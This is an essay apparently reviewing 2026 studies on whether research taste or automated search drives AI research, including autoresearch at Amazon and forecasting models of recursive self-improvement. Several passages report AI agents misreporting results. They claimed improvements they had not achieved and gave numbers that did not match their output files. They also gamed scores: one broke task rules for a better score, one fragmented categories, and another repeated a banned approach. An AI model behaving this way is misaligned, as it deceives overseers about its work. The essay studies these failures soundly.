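When each test takes a lot of computing power, a company can't run enough of them to make up for bad choices. Foster and colleagues point out that a full test of an idea in AI can take anywhere from hours to decades of chip time. If a company can do only three large training runs this year and chooses the ideas at random, the best will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A judge whose ratings have a 0.34 correlation with the quality of the ideas can get the same result from one run, leaving the other two for something else. Having an AI come up with a million more ideas overnight doesn't help, because the company can't test them. How often AI companies are in this position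 depends on how much computing power they have.

The same formula applies to an unreliable test as to a judge with imperfect taste. Suppose luck moves the score twice as much as the real differences between ideas do. The correlation between score and true quality is then 1/√(1 + 2²) ≈ 0.45, and the best-scoring of 100 ideas has an average quality of only 1.12. A perfect test of five ideas would do better. If the researcher instead used the 100 runs to test 25 ideas four times each and averaged the scores, the result would rise to 1.39, still far below the 2.51 that a perfect test of 100 ideas would give.

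AI agents don't always take this precaution. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined agents' records of their own experiments, including some from a speedrun, a contest to train a model as fast as possible. Rerunning the same setup changed the error more than most changes to the setup did, and the agents claimed improvements several times more often than they achieved them. Of the 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that wasn't real. The agents had plenty of trials but wasted most of the follow-ups because they lacked the part of experimental taste needed to interpret results.

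Scores can also mislead because an idea has to be written as a program before anyone can test it, and some programs are better written than others. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had AI write several programs for the same idea, picked the best, and compared it with fresh programs for that idea. The chosen program was around 0.4 percentage points more accurate, so a little of its success came from the program rather than the idea. The effect may be limited to a few tasks, since in one analysis it almost vanished when they removed one of the 31 tasks.

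Repeating a test can correct for bad luck, but not for a score that measures the wrong thing. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) uses the term "inversion" for cases where the candidate with the higher overall score is worse because it improves the average by damaging something important. In the nine-language project, suppose a filter throws out most of the Zulu pages and the other eight languages improve enough to raise the average. Anyone who needs a model that works in Zulu should reject the filter, but a search that selects only on the average will keep it. More trials make this worse, because a search through 10,000 filters will find more ways to raise the average at the expense of Zulu than a search through ten.

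How the agent gets its feedback matters too. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), Claude agents made real progress on eight datasets while learning only whether each new model beat their previous best. Other agents, given the test data itself and told to maximize the score at all costs, often got illusory results. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their score was more than 10 percent better than on data they hadn't seen. A company can avoid much of this by hiding the test data, but someone has to think of doing so and decide what to hide.

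Ruthenis most doubted the condition that results from small models would hold for large ones. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means that the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days, with 800 hours of total work that cost about $18,000. But the models were small, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production, so the score was a poor guide to the models Anthropic cared about.

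Greenblatt agrees that this is where trial and error is weakest. He told Patel that the hardest part of AI research to verify is probably judgments about large experiments, because a company gets only a few tries. He thinks companies can reduce the problem by training smaller models more often, as they have already done to some extent, and by testing changes with small fine-tuning runs on a large model. Large training runs often fail because of subtle bugs, and he expects AI to get good at finding these, since a company can plant bugs in a training recipe and reward the AI for spotting them. These are reasonable ways to learn more from small experiments, but someone still has to choose which large runs to do, and Greenblatt thought AI might struggle most with this.

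Even with cheap, accurate tests, some research can't happen in parallel. If every experiment takes a week and depends on the result of the one before, fifty of them take about a year, however many copies of the AI are running. This is why the AI 2027 forecasters guessed that thirty times as many researchers would make progress only about three times faster. Better taste would save time by reducing the number of experiments needed.

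Copies of the same AI may also tend to have the same ideas. The table's figures are for independent ideas. If the copies share blind spots, so that the quality of any two ideas has a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 ideas is only as good as the best of 16 independent ones. The AI 2027 forecasters guessed that a lack of variety among AI researchers could reduce their speed by anywhere from a twentieth to nearly three quarters. A company could lessen this effect by using several different models, or by giving each copy a different starting point, as Anthropic did with its nine copies of Claude.

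### Research that leans toward the score

Some AI research meets all these conditions, such as writing faster code for chips or, if researchers repeat their runs, making a small model train faster. A company could automate most of this work with AI that has little judgment about what to try next. A person would need taste to choose the problem and design the score, but one good score can guide thousands of attempts. In Anthropic's experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the agents came up with their own methods, but the researchers had already chosen the problem and found a way to score it.

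Research done this way will tend to focus on problems where results can be scored. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* shows this happening even in work meant to make AI safer. Because success in alignment research is hard to measure, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of common failures, such as deception, flattering users and giving in to requests that a model should refuse. This work is useful, but if the most dangerous kind of deception is one that no benchmark detects, a search through any number of training methods won't target it. In the sleepwalking scenario, alignment research falls behind for this reason.

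The bias also matters outside the company. Greenblatt told Patel that AI could transform the world without being good at politics if it were extremely good at designing chips, building factories and robots, and training new AI. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns but no idea how to influence Parliament. People might then depend on research they struggled to understand.

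Greenblatt expects AI to be somewhat less lopsided than this. He thinks progress on checkable tasks already carries over, though unevenly, to work that is hard to verify, and that an AI able to automate research would probably be a fairly good scientist in general. He expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that can beat humans at every job, including Texas politics, probably within a year after that.

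## What automated search has achieved in mathematics and machine learning

Mathematics meets most of the conditions under which trial and error can replace taste. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation and get the same answer every time, and a correct proof doesn't fail at a larger scale. In 2026 AI systems began solving large numbers of well-known open problems, so mathematics gives a good idea of how far search can go when checking is easy.

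### Problems that people had already posed

In May 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It followed with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August and released hundreds more results on October 6.

OpenAI's October release contains 722 papers in 372 groups, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is about one group for every eleven problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing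 AI progress in mathematics*. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, the whole effort took about 12,000 such hours. OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

A failed attempt used only a few hours of computing, so OpenAI could skip one part of problem selection, judging which problems were tractable. Mathematicians had already judged which problems were important when they posed them and kept returning to them.

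The low cost of each attempt also doesn't explain how the model found any particular proof. There are astronomically many possible arguments even a few pages long, so a model that succeeds within hours must be good at guessing which approaches are promising. This skill is a mathematical version of experimental taste. The model presumably learned it by practicing on problems with checkable answers, which is how Greenblatt expects AI to learn taste in machine learning.

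The best example may be matrix multiplication. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4 in October, and an AI-generated proof in November that no method can do better. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 tables takes about a trillion steps by the school method, three billion with an exponent of 2.37 and one billion with 9/4.

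A search program can look for faster methods by generating candidates and testing them. But testing could not establish the result of the November proof, which covers every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of. The result also went against what many experts expected, so a search that relied on their instincts would have looked in the wrong place. People chose the question, which researchers had been working on for more than fifty years.

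The minimum spanning tree problem asks for the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that solves it in time proportional to the size of the network, without using random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified the work. AI supplied ideas that would once have come from a talented researcher, but the problem was already famous.

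Cases where an AI also picked the problem are harder to find. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent told to find an open problem in mathematics, quantum information or theoretical computer science and improve on the best known result. It had three runs, each with a $30 limit. The first took under two hours, cost $9.86 and found nothing new. The agent would have announced a code that was already public as a new record if an automatic audit had not caught the mistake. The two later runs ended in near misses, including a sorting network (a fixed series of comparisons that should put any list in order) that left one input out of place. Because the budget was so small, these failures are weak evidence about what a stronger system could do. But the instructions limited the agent to problems whose best result a program can check exactly, so people had still chosen the kind of problem it could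 work on.

### Patel's argument from mathematics to AI research

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, traces how models went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023, to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward. Patel thinks AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, largely because of this record.

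Ord objected that although AI is starting to automate proof, there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either, and thinks this weakness matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, so inventing group theory mattered far more than settling any one conjecture. AI companies want cheaper training and smarter models, and they can use a change that works without knowing why. Testing thousands of possible improvements to a training recipe could therefore be extremely valuable, even though grinding through thousands of conjectures has limited value in mathematics.

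Patel adds that progress in AI has often come from persistence and from connecting existing ideas, and that current models are unusually good at both. One example is the transformer, invented in 2017. Well before then, many researchers had seen that attention, a mechanism that lets a model draw directly on any part of its input, could make training easier to run in parallel and carry information across long passages. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Ruthenis had used the same invention to argue that taste is essential. Both could be right if combining the ideas was easy but knowing which combination deserved a large training run was hard.

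The best objection to Patel's argument is that checking an answer costs far more in AI research than in mathematics. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems because a failure wasted only a few hours of computing and a success produced a proof that others could check. No company could afford 4,000 full-size training runs to test changes to its best model. Mathematics is an imperfect preview of AI research because it is, as Patel says, wholly verifiable.

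Patel's other evidence has a similar limit. METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI, but somebody has to scope those tasks. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel discusses a comment from a reader who uses AI at work every day and doesn't see anything like the progress the essay describes. Patel has also argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. Ordinary jobs are also seldom as well scoped as a conjecture.

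### Beating published results in machine learning

In 2025, Google was using automated search to improve its own systems. Its AlphaEvolve agent used Gemini models to write and modify programs, building on the versions that scored well. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, note that it made a key program used in training Gemini 23 percent faster and recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing power through better scheduling. Engineers chose what to improve, and a computer could measure whether a new version was better.

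ScientistTwo, also from Google, handles more varied problems. Its developers gave it 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine learning conferences (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, *ScientistTwo*, 2026). People supplied the datasets and the measures of success as well as the problems, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out in a comparison of such systems.

For each paper, ScientistTwo lists the weaknesses of the published method, proposes fixes and ranks them by novelty. It tests the top-ranked ideas on part of the benchmark, drops the bad ones, adjusts the promising ones and runs the ones that remain on the whole benchmark. In later rounds it uses records of earlier successes and failures to propose more ideas. This search involves a little research taste, since the system decides which ideas to test and when to give up on one.

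Nam and colleagues' system beat the published result on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2 percent but the median was only 7.7 percent, so a few very large gains pulled up the average. Some of the gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same benchmark scores to choose which ideas to keep and to measure how much the method had improved. A typical problem took two to three days, while a conference paper can take a human team several months. The typical cost was about $3,800 per problem, which suggests a total of around $400,000, a small budget for a company.

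The quality of the resulting papers is harder to judge. Nine experienced reviewers found 33 of them as good overall as the accepted human papers, but slightly preferred the human papers' methods. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet consistently produce work good enough for a spotlight or oral presentation at a conference. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) tested other AI systems on 152 papers chosen for oral presentation at the ICLR conference. Starting from similar background information, the systems often didn't make the same key decisions as the human authors. A different decision could be just as good, so this is only weak evidence that the systems have worse taste.

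Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, gave agents more freedom. They named 13 areas of computer science, such as operating systems and computer vision, and let three commercial agents choose their own questions, run the experiments and write the papers. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference, and the main weakness was experimental rigor. Some agents reported numbers that didn't match their own output files. Others tested an idea on one small dataset with one model, or left out parts of the experiment they had planned. Mismatched numbers appeared in 5 percent of papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31 percent by Claude Code and 77 percent by Kimi Code.

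Agents may do worse when they choose the problem themselves than when people choose it, but other differences between the studies could also explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues used older models and spent about $9 per paper, roughly one four-hundredth of ScientistTwo's budget. Their agents also made careless mistakes, which better models and automatic checks might prevent. ScientistTwo includes such checks, and its developers threw out one result because the code had broken the task's rules to get a better score.

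Zhang and colleagues also tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI referee that ScientistTwo's developers later used for some of their evaluation. It favored accepting 76 percent of a sample of papers that ICLR had accepted, but also 52 percent of papers that ICLR had rejected. ScientistTwo's 72 percent pass rate with this referee is therefore much weaker evidence than the opinions of the nine human reviewers.

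### Twelve weeks of autoresearch at Amazon

In March 2026, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program that does a very simple form of trial and error. A language model edits a training script, trains a small model for about five minutes on one chip, and keeps the edit if the small model's error falls. Cunningham and Shetty report that in about two days the agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made it about 11 percent faster to train a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Karpathy said the improvements were real and he had missed them when working by hand, but that this was not yet ground-breaking research.

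*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same approach on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system, in more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks. One part places books on a kind of map so that books a customer might buy next are close together. The score is how often the customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books. Each experiment took between 9 and 19 hours on several chips. Chandran and colleagues gradually changed how the search worked.

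| Who was searching | Best score |
|---|---|
| Engineers working by hand for four weeks | 3.79% |
| An agent that could change only settings and model design | 3.73% |
| An agent that could rewrite the whole script | 4.17% |
| The same, plus an AI that fixed bugs before each run | 5.48% |
| The same, plus an AI that suggested a new direction when progress stalled | 6.90% |

With the bug fixer in place, the agent spent five experiments combining the same compressed data in slightly different ways, with smaller and smaller gains. The third AI then pointed out that the problem was in the data and suggested describing each book by the other books that people bought with it. Three experiments later the score was 5.98 percent, and further work on the same idea raised it to 6.90 percent. The 6.90 figure was the best of several test dates, and the average over 11 dates was 6.18 percent. Chandran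 and colleagues added the extra AIs one after another without a controlled comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from running more experiments.

The other part of the recommendation system sorts books into nested categories, and each experiment on it took less than an hour on one chip. The agent nearly doubled the score on its own, from 0.348 to 0.691. People then redirected the search three times between runs. The score was 0.692 after the first change, 0.633 after the second and 0.735 after the third. A rule that people had added to keep the categories sensible caused part of the drop after the second change.

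Chandran and colleagues conclude that an agent can optimize well within one approach but needs outside help to change approaches. That describes both projects, but in the book-map project the help came from another language model, which was given the history of the search and asked to suggest somewhere else to look. So at least some of the taste that the search lacked was already available in AI, and it became useful once someone designed a system to use it. In the other project, people redirected the search, with mixed results.

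Other failures look more like a lack of sense. At least six times, the agent tried training for 100 passes through the data, although its instructions banned this because it had already failed. It also found that it could raise the category score by splitting books into more and more groups, until the smallest held a single book and nobody could browse them. The agent never questioned the score, so people had to notice the problem and add a limit. In the book-map project, however, it solved a problem that no one had given it. During an unrelated experiment, it noticed that about 83 percent of books were missing from the map because there was no record of customers buying them with other books. It used the books' descriptions to place them, which increased coverage 5.8 times. It could do this only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data, but this is still a small,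 real example of an AI choosing a problem.

### Whether search runs out of easy gains

Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, explain this pattern of quick gains followed by stalling with a comparison to picking apples. A robot works quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower part of the tree. People are slower and can reach everything. Let *λ* be the share of apples within the robot's reach, and let *h* and *a* be the amounts of work done by humans and by AI agents, with one unit being enough to find about 63 percent of the apples within reach. The share of apples left on the tree is then

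*λ* × exp(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − *λ*) × exp(−*h*)

The first term represents the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only people can pick. With a lot of agent work, the first term shrinks to almost nothing and leaves (1 − *λ*) × exp(−*h*). The same amount would remain if people had done −ln(1 − *λ*) more units of work without agents. If agents can reach 40 percent of the apples, a lot of agent work is equivalent to about 0.51 units of human work, however much people have already done. After that, more agent work adds almost nothing, and progress continues at the human rate.

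The model also gives a rule for dividing a budget. Suppose agents can reach 40 percent of the apples, and a dollar spent on agents finds those apples ten times as fast as a dollar spent on people. The best plan is to use agents until they have picked five sixths of the apples they can reach, then spend the rest of the budget on people. Cunningham and Shetty estimated in one place that agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth about a week of professional work, and in another about a month, but running the same agent twice wouldn't double the improvement.

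Data from long searches support the idea of diminishing returns. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes 10,469 experiments in which AI agents chose model designs and training settings. The best score after *N* experiments approached a ceiling, with the remaining gap proportional to *N* to the power of −0.11. On that curve, ten times as many experiments close about 22 percent of the gap, and closing half of it takes about 550 times as many. ScientistTwo's gains also shrank in later rounds, and most of its best ideas came early. But when its developers ran the whole process three times on one problem, starting each new cycle from the previous winning method, the cycles gained 10.9, 9.6 and 8.2 percent. On that problem, at least, many easy gains remained after one search. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports that several competing agents, including its own system, matched or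 beat human experts on all five of its tasks, and that such agents quickly converge on solutions of similar quality. This is what one would expect if they were all finding the same easy improvements.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Shallow and moderately difficult ideas, such as adjusting a setting or adopting a new software library, account for a factor of about 21, and deeper ideas for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Ideas imported from elsewhere with little change contributed a factor of 6.7, and ideas invented for the contest only 1.6.

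These figures support the case for search, because they suggest that most progress on a well-defined problem doesn't require a deep insight. They also suggest that the supply of existing ideas to import runs out. Only one of the first 20 records was based on a newly invented idea, compared with a third of those since January 2025. The early invention was Muon, an improved method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. It cut training time by 21 percent, and developers later used it in models far larger than the contest's, such as Kimi K2.

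Four records credit an AI system alongside a person. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, and Cunningham and Shetty give the savings for two of them, only about 1 percent each. One AI system noticed that the training code had been ignoring a setting for months, which every human contestant had missed. METR warns that four records can't show whether agents have shallower ideas than people, and that many recent human records were just as modest. Nobody knows how much the human partners guided the AI or how many attempts failed. In a July 2026 report, METR wrote that accounts of AI contributions to optimization problems tend to favor successes and that these contributions are hard to compare with human effort.

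The model leaves out two things that help search. The first is that a field's easy discoveries include ideas already known in other fields. Wu and Hsieh (2026), in *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, used AI agents to improve how the travel company Trip.com ranks search results. A ranking model designed by people had improved results by 0.118 percent, and the agents added 0.083 percent in about a week. The agents' most useful proposals were standard practice in language and image processing that the company had never adopted. Language models can help find such ideas because they are trained on text from many fields.

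Automated search can also solve more problems as models improve. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new generation of models to produce a burst of gains, then stall. Early in 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao observed that AI had helped solve about fifty of Erdős's open problems and that some six hundred remained. He thought the next big advance in models might solve a few more. By October a stronger model was producing hundreds of results on other open problems, a far bigger jump than he had suggested. So even if one model runs out of easy gains, that doesn't show that the next will need human ideas to make progress.

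When AI is used for AI research, the improvements it finds can produce better AI, which can then find more. Cunningham and Shetty show that this process sustains itself without people only if each gain in AI's ability to find improvements brings enough new ones within reach to produce at least as large a gain in the next generation. Nobody has measured how many new improvements come within reach. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that training a model from scratch offers relatively few easy-to-find improvements, because it takes so long to learn whether a change works at scale, and that prompts and the software around a model offer more.

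Even easy improvements can take a lot of computing to find. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a search in which Claude Opus 4.8 proposed changes to a large company's recommendation model. Each of the 131 rounds trained seven candidates, plus an extra run to measure random variation, and each run used 64 chips for about four hours, for a total of roughly 270,000 chip-hours. People still designed the search and checked its results.

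## How far limited computing power makes taste necessary

If the 131 rounds of the recommendation-model search ran one after another, training alone took about 22 days. With ten times as many chips, Claude could have tried 70 candidates per round instead of seven, but each round would still have taken four hours. If candidate quality follows a bell curve, the best of 70 is about 2.4 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.35 for the best of seven. The extra chips would therefore increase the best candidate's lead over the average by only about three quarters.

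Jaffe and Sherburn make the same point about their benchmark, which gives each researcher one chip and 40 hours. Extra hours let a researcher use the results of one experiment to design the next, whereas extra chips only allow more experiments in each round. Better taste, unlike extra chips, can reduce the number of rounds a researcher needs to reach the same result.

Companies also need chips for work other than experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of models. OpenAI therefore had little to gain by moving chips from final training to experiments. Running AI researchers also takes chips away from experiments, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used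 to run its own coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months.

A company that splits its chips among many small experiments may miss breakthroughs that help only at large scale. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson give two examples of such breakthroughs: the transformer and mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each input. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that better methods make training about 2.5 times more efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. They add that researchers may have found methods that suit large models simply because companies were building large models. If so, a company with less computing power might look for different methods and still do well.

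### How the AI Futures Model weighs taste against chips

The AI Futures Project built a forecasting model that puts taste and computing power in one equation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how it simulates an AI company in three stages. AI first takes over coding, then acquires the research taste of the best human researcher, and then improves itself without human help. The central equation is

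research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is roughly how much experimental work the company gets done. It depends on experimental compute and on coding labor, which includes the work of AI coders. A reader who had discussed the model with its builders gave the details in a comment. Experimental compute counts only to the power of 0.65, so doubling the chips raises throughput by at most about 57 percent. Coding labor can only partly make up for a shortage of chips, so even unlimited coding labor can't raise throughput above a ceiling that depends on the chips. The builders were very unsure how high this ceiling is, and thought unlimited coding labor might make research anywhere from 2 to 200 times faster.

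Progress is proportional to taste. The builders gave the median researcher at an AI company a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, so the same experiments produce 3.7 times as much progress with the second researcher's taste. Even with unlimited coding, a company whose AIs had only median taste would need 3.7 to the power of 1/0.65, or about 7.5, times as many chips to match a company whose AIs had top human taste. The world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the first company's supply grew at that rate, it would take about 20 months to make up for the missing taste.

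### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

The second equation describes how research effort improves software:

dS/dt = S^(1−*β*) × research effort

*S* is software efficiency, meaning how much a company gets from a given amount of training compute, and dS/dt is how fast it is rising. The number *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0, constant effort doubles software efficiency at regular intervals. If *β* is 1, constant effort adds the same amount each month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

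Better software also makes better AI. The AI Futures Model measures AI ability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and assumes that AI taste rises with it. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. To see what taste can do by itself, hold the chips and experiment throughput constant. Effective compute then grows only as fast as *S*, so taste is proportional to S^*m*. Substituting this into the second equation gives

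dS/dt ∝ S^(1−*β*) × S^*m* = S^(1+*m*−*β*)

Dividing by *S* gives the growth rate of software, which is proportional to S^(*m*−*β*). If *m* is greater than *β*, progress speeds up as software improves, even without more chips or coders. The builders call this a taste-only singularity. If *m* is less than *β*, taste improves too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress slows down. Either way, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(*β*−*m*) times as long as the one before.

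The table shows the case where *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient.

| *m* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 1.0 | 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 14 months | 81 months |

A modest change in *m* therefore makes a difference of almost five years. The top row can't continue forever, because the doublings get so short that infinitely many of them would fit into 31 months. The AI Futures Model avoids this by limiting how good taste and software can become.

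In December 2025, the median estimates were 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for *β*, so the typical simulation had no taste-only singularity. The builders found that each doubling of research speed would take about 20 percent longer than the last. Counting doublings of research speed rather than software efficiency changes the ratio slightly but not the condition. Because the builders were uncertain about both numbers, 38 percent of their simulations did have a taste-only singularity.

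The estimate of *m* was mostly a guess, since nobody had measured how fast AI taste was improving. The builders looked at how quickly AI had moved from poor to excellent human performance on other skills and assumed that taste would be similar. The reader who wrote out the equations also doubted that they apply far above human level. The equations imply that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have ideas about 50 times as good, and nobody knows whether ideas that good exist.

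### Putting measured taste into the forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal measures experimental taste with a compute multiplier, the experimental compute a human expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute an AI needs to reach it. They compared each AI's multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. The multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain in ECI since December 2025, compared with every 15.7 points before that.

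They then ran the AI Futures Model 10,000 times with the settings Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, which assumed that taste doubles about every 8 points. They ran it again with taste doubling every 4.6 points. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
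| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that taste improves as quickly per ECI point in a company's largest projects as it does on single-chip tasks with quick, reliable scores. They also assume the trend will continue, although it is less than a year old and the gains so far came mostly from better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. Progress might slow if the next gains require new ideas. TasteVal doesn't measure problem selection at all, and if that improves more slowly than experimental taste, the results in the right-hand column are too high.

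They also give two reasons the true trend might be faster. Companies run many experiments in parallel, and AI may be improving faster at that than at working through experiments one at a time. Companies also may not yet be training AI specifically for experimental taste, so the gains so far could be a by-product of general improvement.

The table also makes the measurement look more precise than it is. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 4.6 figure runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes the 8 points Kokotajlo assumed. TasteVal is good evidence that experimental taste has been improving quickly, but it can't yet rule out Kokotajlo's slower rate.

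### Whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask a similar question without relying on taste. They study when recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps making better AI, would speed up progress with no extra people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling the efficiency of training methods would raise an AI's ECI score by about 7 points. Past progress suggests that research effort must also triple to keep methods improving at the same pace, because the easiest ideas are gone. To sustain that pace, the 7-point gain would have to make research three times as productive, equivalent to about 15 percent more research effort for each point.

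They made a rough estimate of the actual figure from two versions of Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little good evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, 7 points would make research only about 1.9 times as productive, well short of the threefold increase needed. The 9 percent is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineering is only one part of research. But it is an average over more than a year, and recent points may have raised productivity more than earlier ones.

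Their calculation counts only one way that better AI helps research, which is by getting more work out of each chip that runs AI researchers. They leave research taste for future work. Jaffe and Sherburn added it by treating better taste as extra experimental compute. On TasteVal, a doubling every 4.6 points is worth about 0.151 per point on a logarithmic scale, where the threshold is 0.154. The total gain per point is then

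(share of spending on experiments) × 0.151 + (share of spending on AI researchers) × *γ*

Here *γ* is how much each ECI point increases the work an AI does per chip, also on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues put it between 0.15 and 0.3. The next table uses the midpoint, 0.225, for three ways of dividing a research budget.

| Humans | AI researchers | Experiments | Gain per point with improving taste | Gain per point with constant taste |
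|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.21 | 0.18 |

In the first row, the research sustains its own acceleration only if taste keeps improving. In the second, a third of the money still goes to human researchers, and even improving taste isn't enough to sustain acceleration. In the third, most of the money goes to AI researchers, and progress can accelerate without better taste. A company can't simply choose the third row, because the calculation uses spending as a sign of how much each input contributes, which makes sense only if the company already divides its budget well. If the research lacks experiments, buying more AI researchers won't supply them.

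Nobody has good measurements of how well AI labor can replace experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues mention one inconclusive attempt and suggest that companies could randomly assign teams different amounts of labor and computing power. They also describe how progress could speed up and then stall. Suppose half the computing used in training goes to a part that AI can improve with little computing, such as the code that runs on the chips, and half to a part where each test takes a lot of computing, such as the model's design. Even if AI reduced the first part's computing to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Further progress would then depend on the larger tests, where good taste saves the most computing.

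### The November 2026 forecasts

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project still expected a longer wait. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated when AI could replace a leading company's human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. They also changed the AI Futures Model to reflect that a company must train a new AI before it benefits from better software. This change made very fast progress less likely in the model.

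According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, staff and computing. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR estimated that the pace had doubled, but it was uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

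Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and said that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

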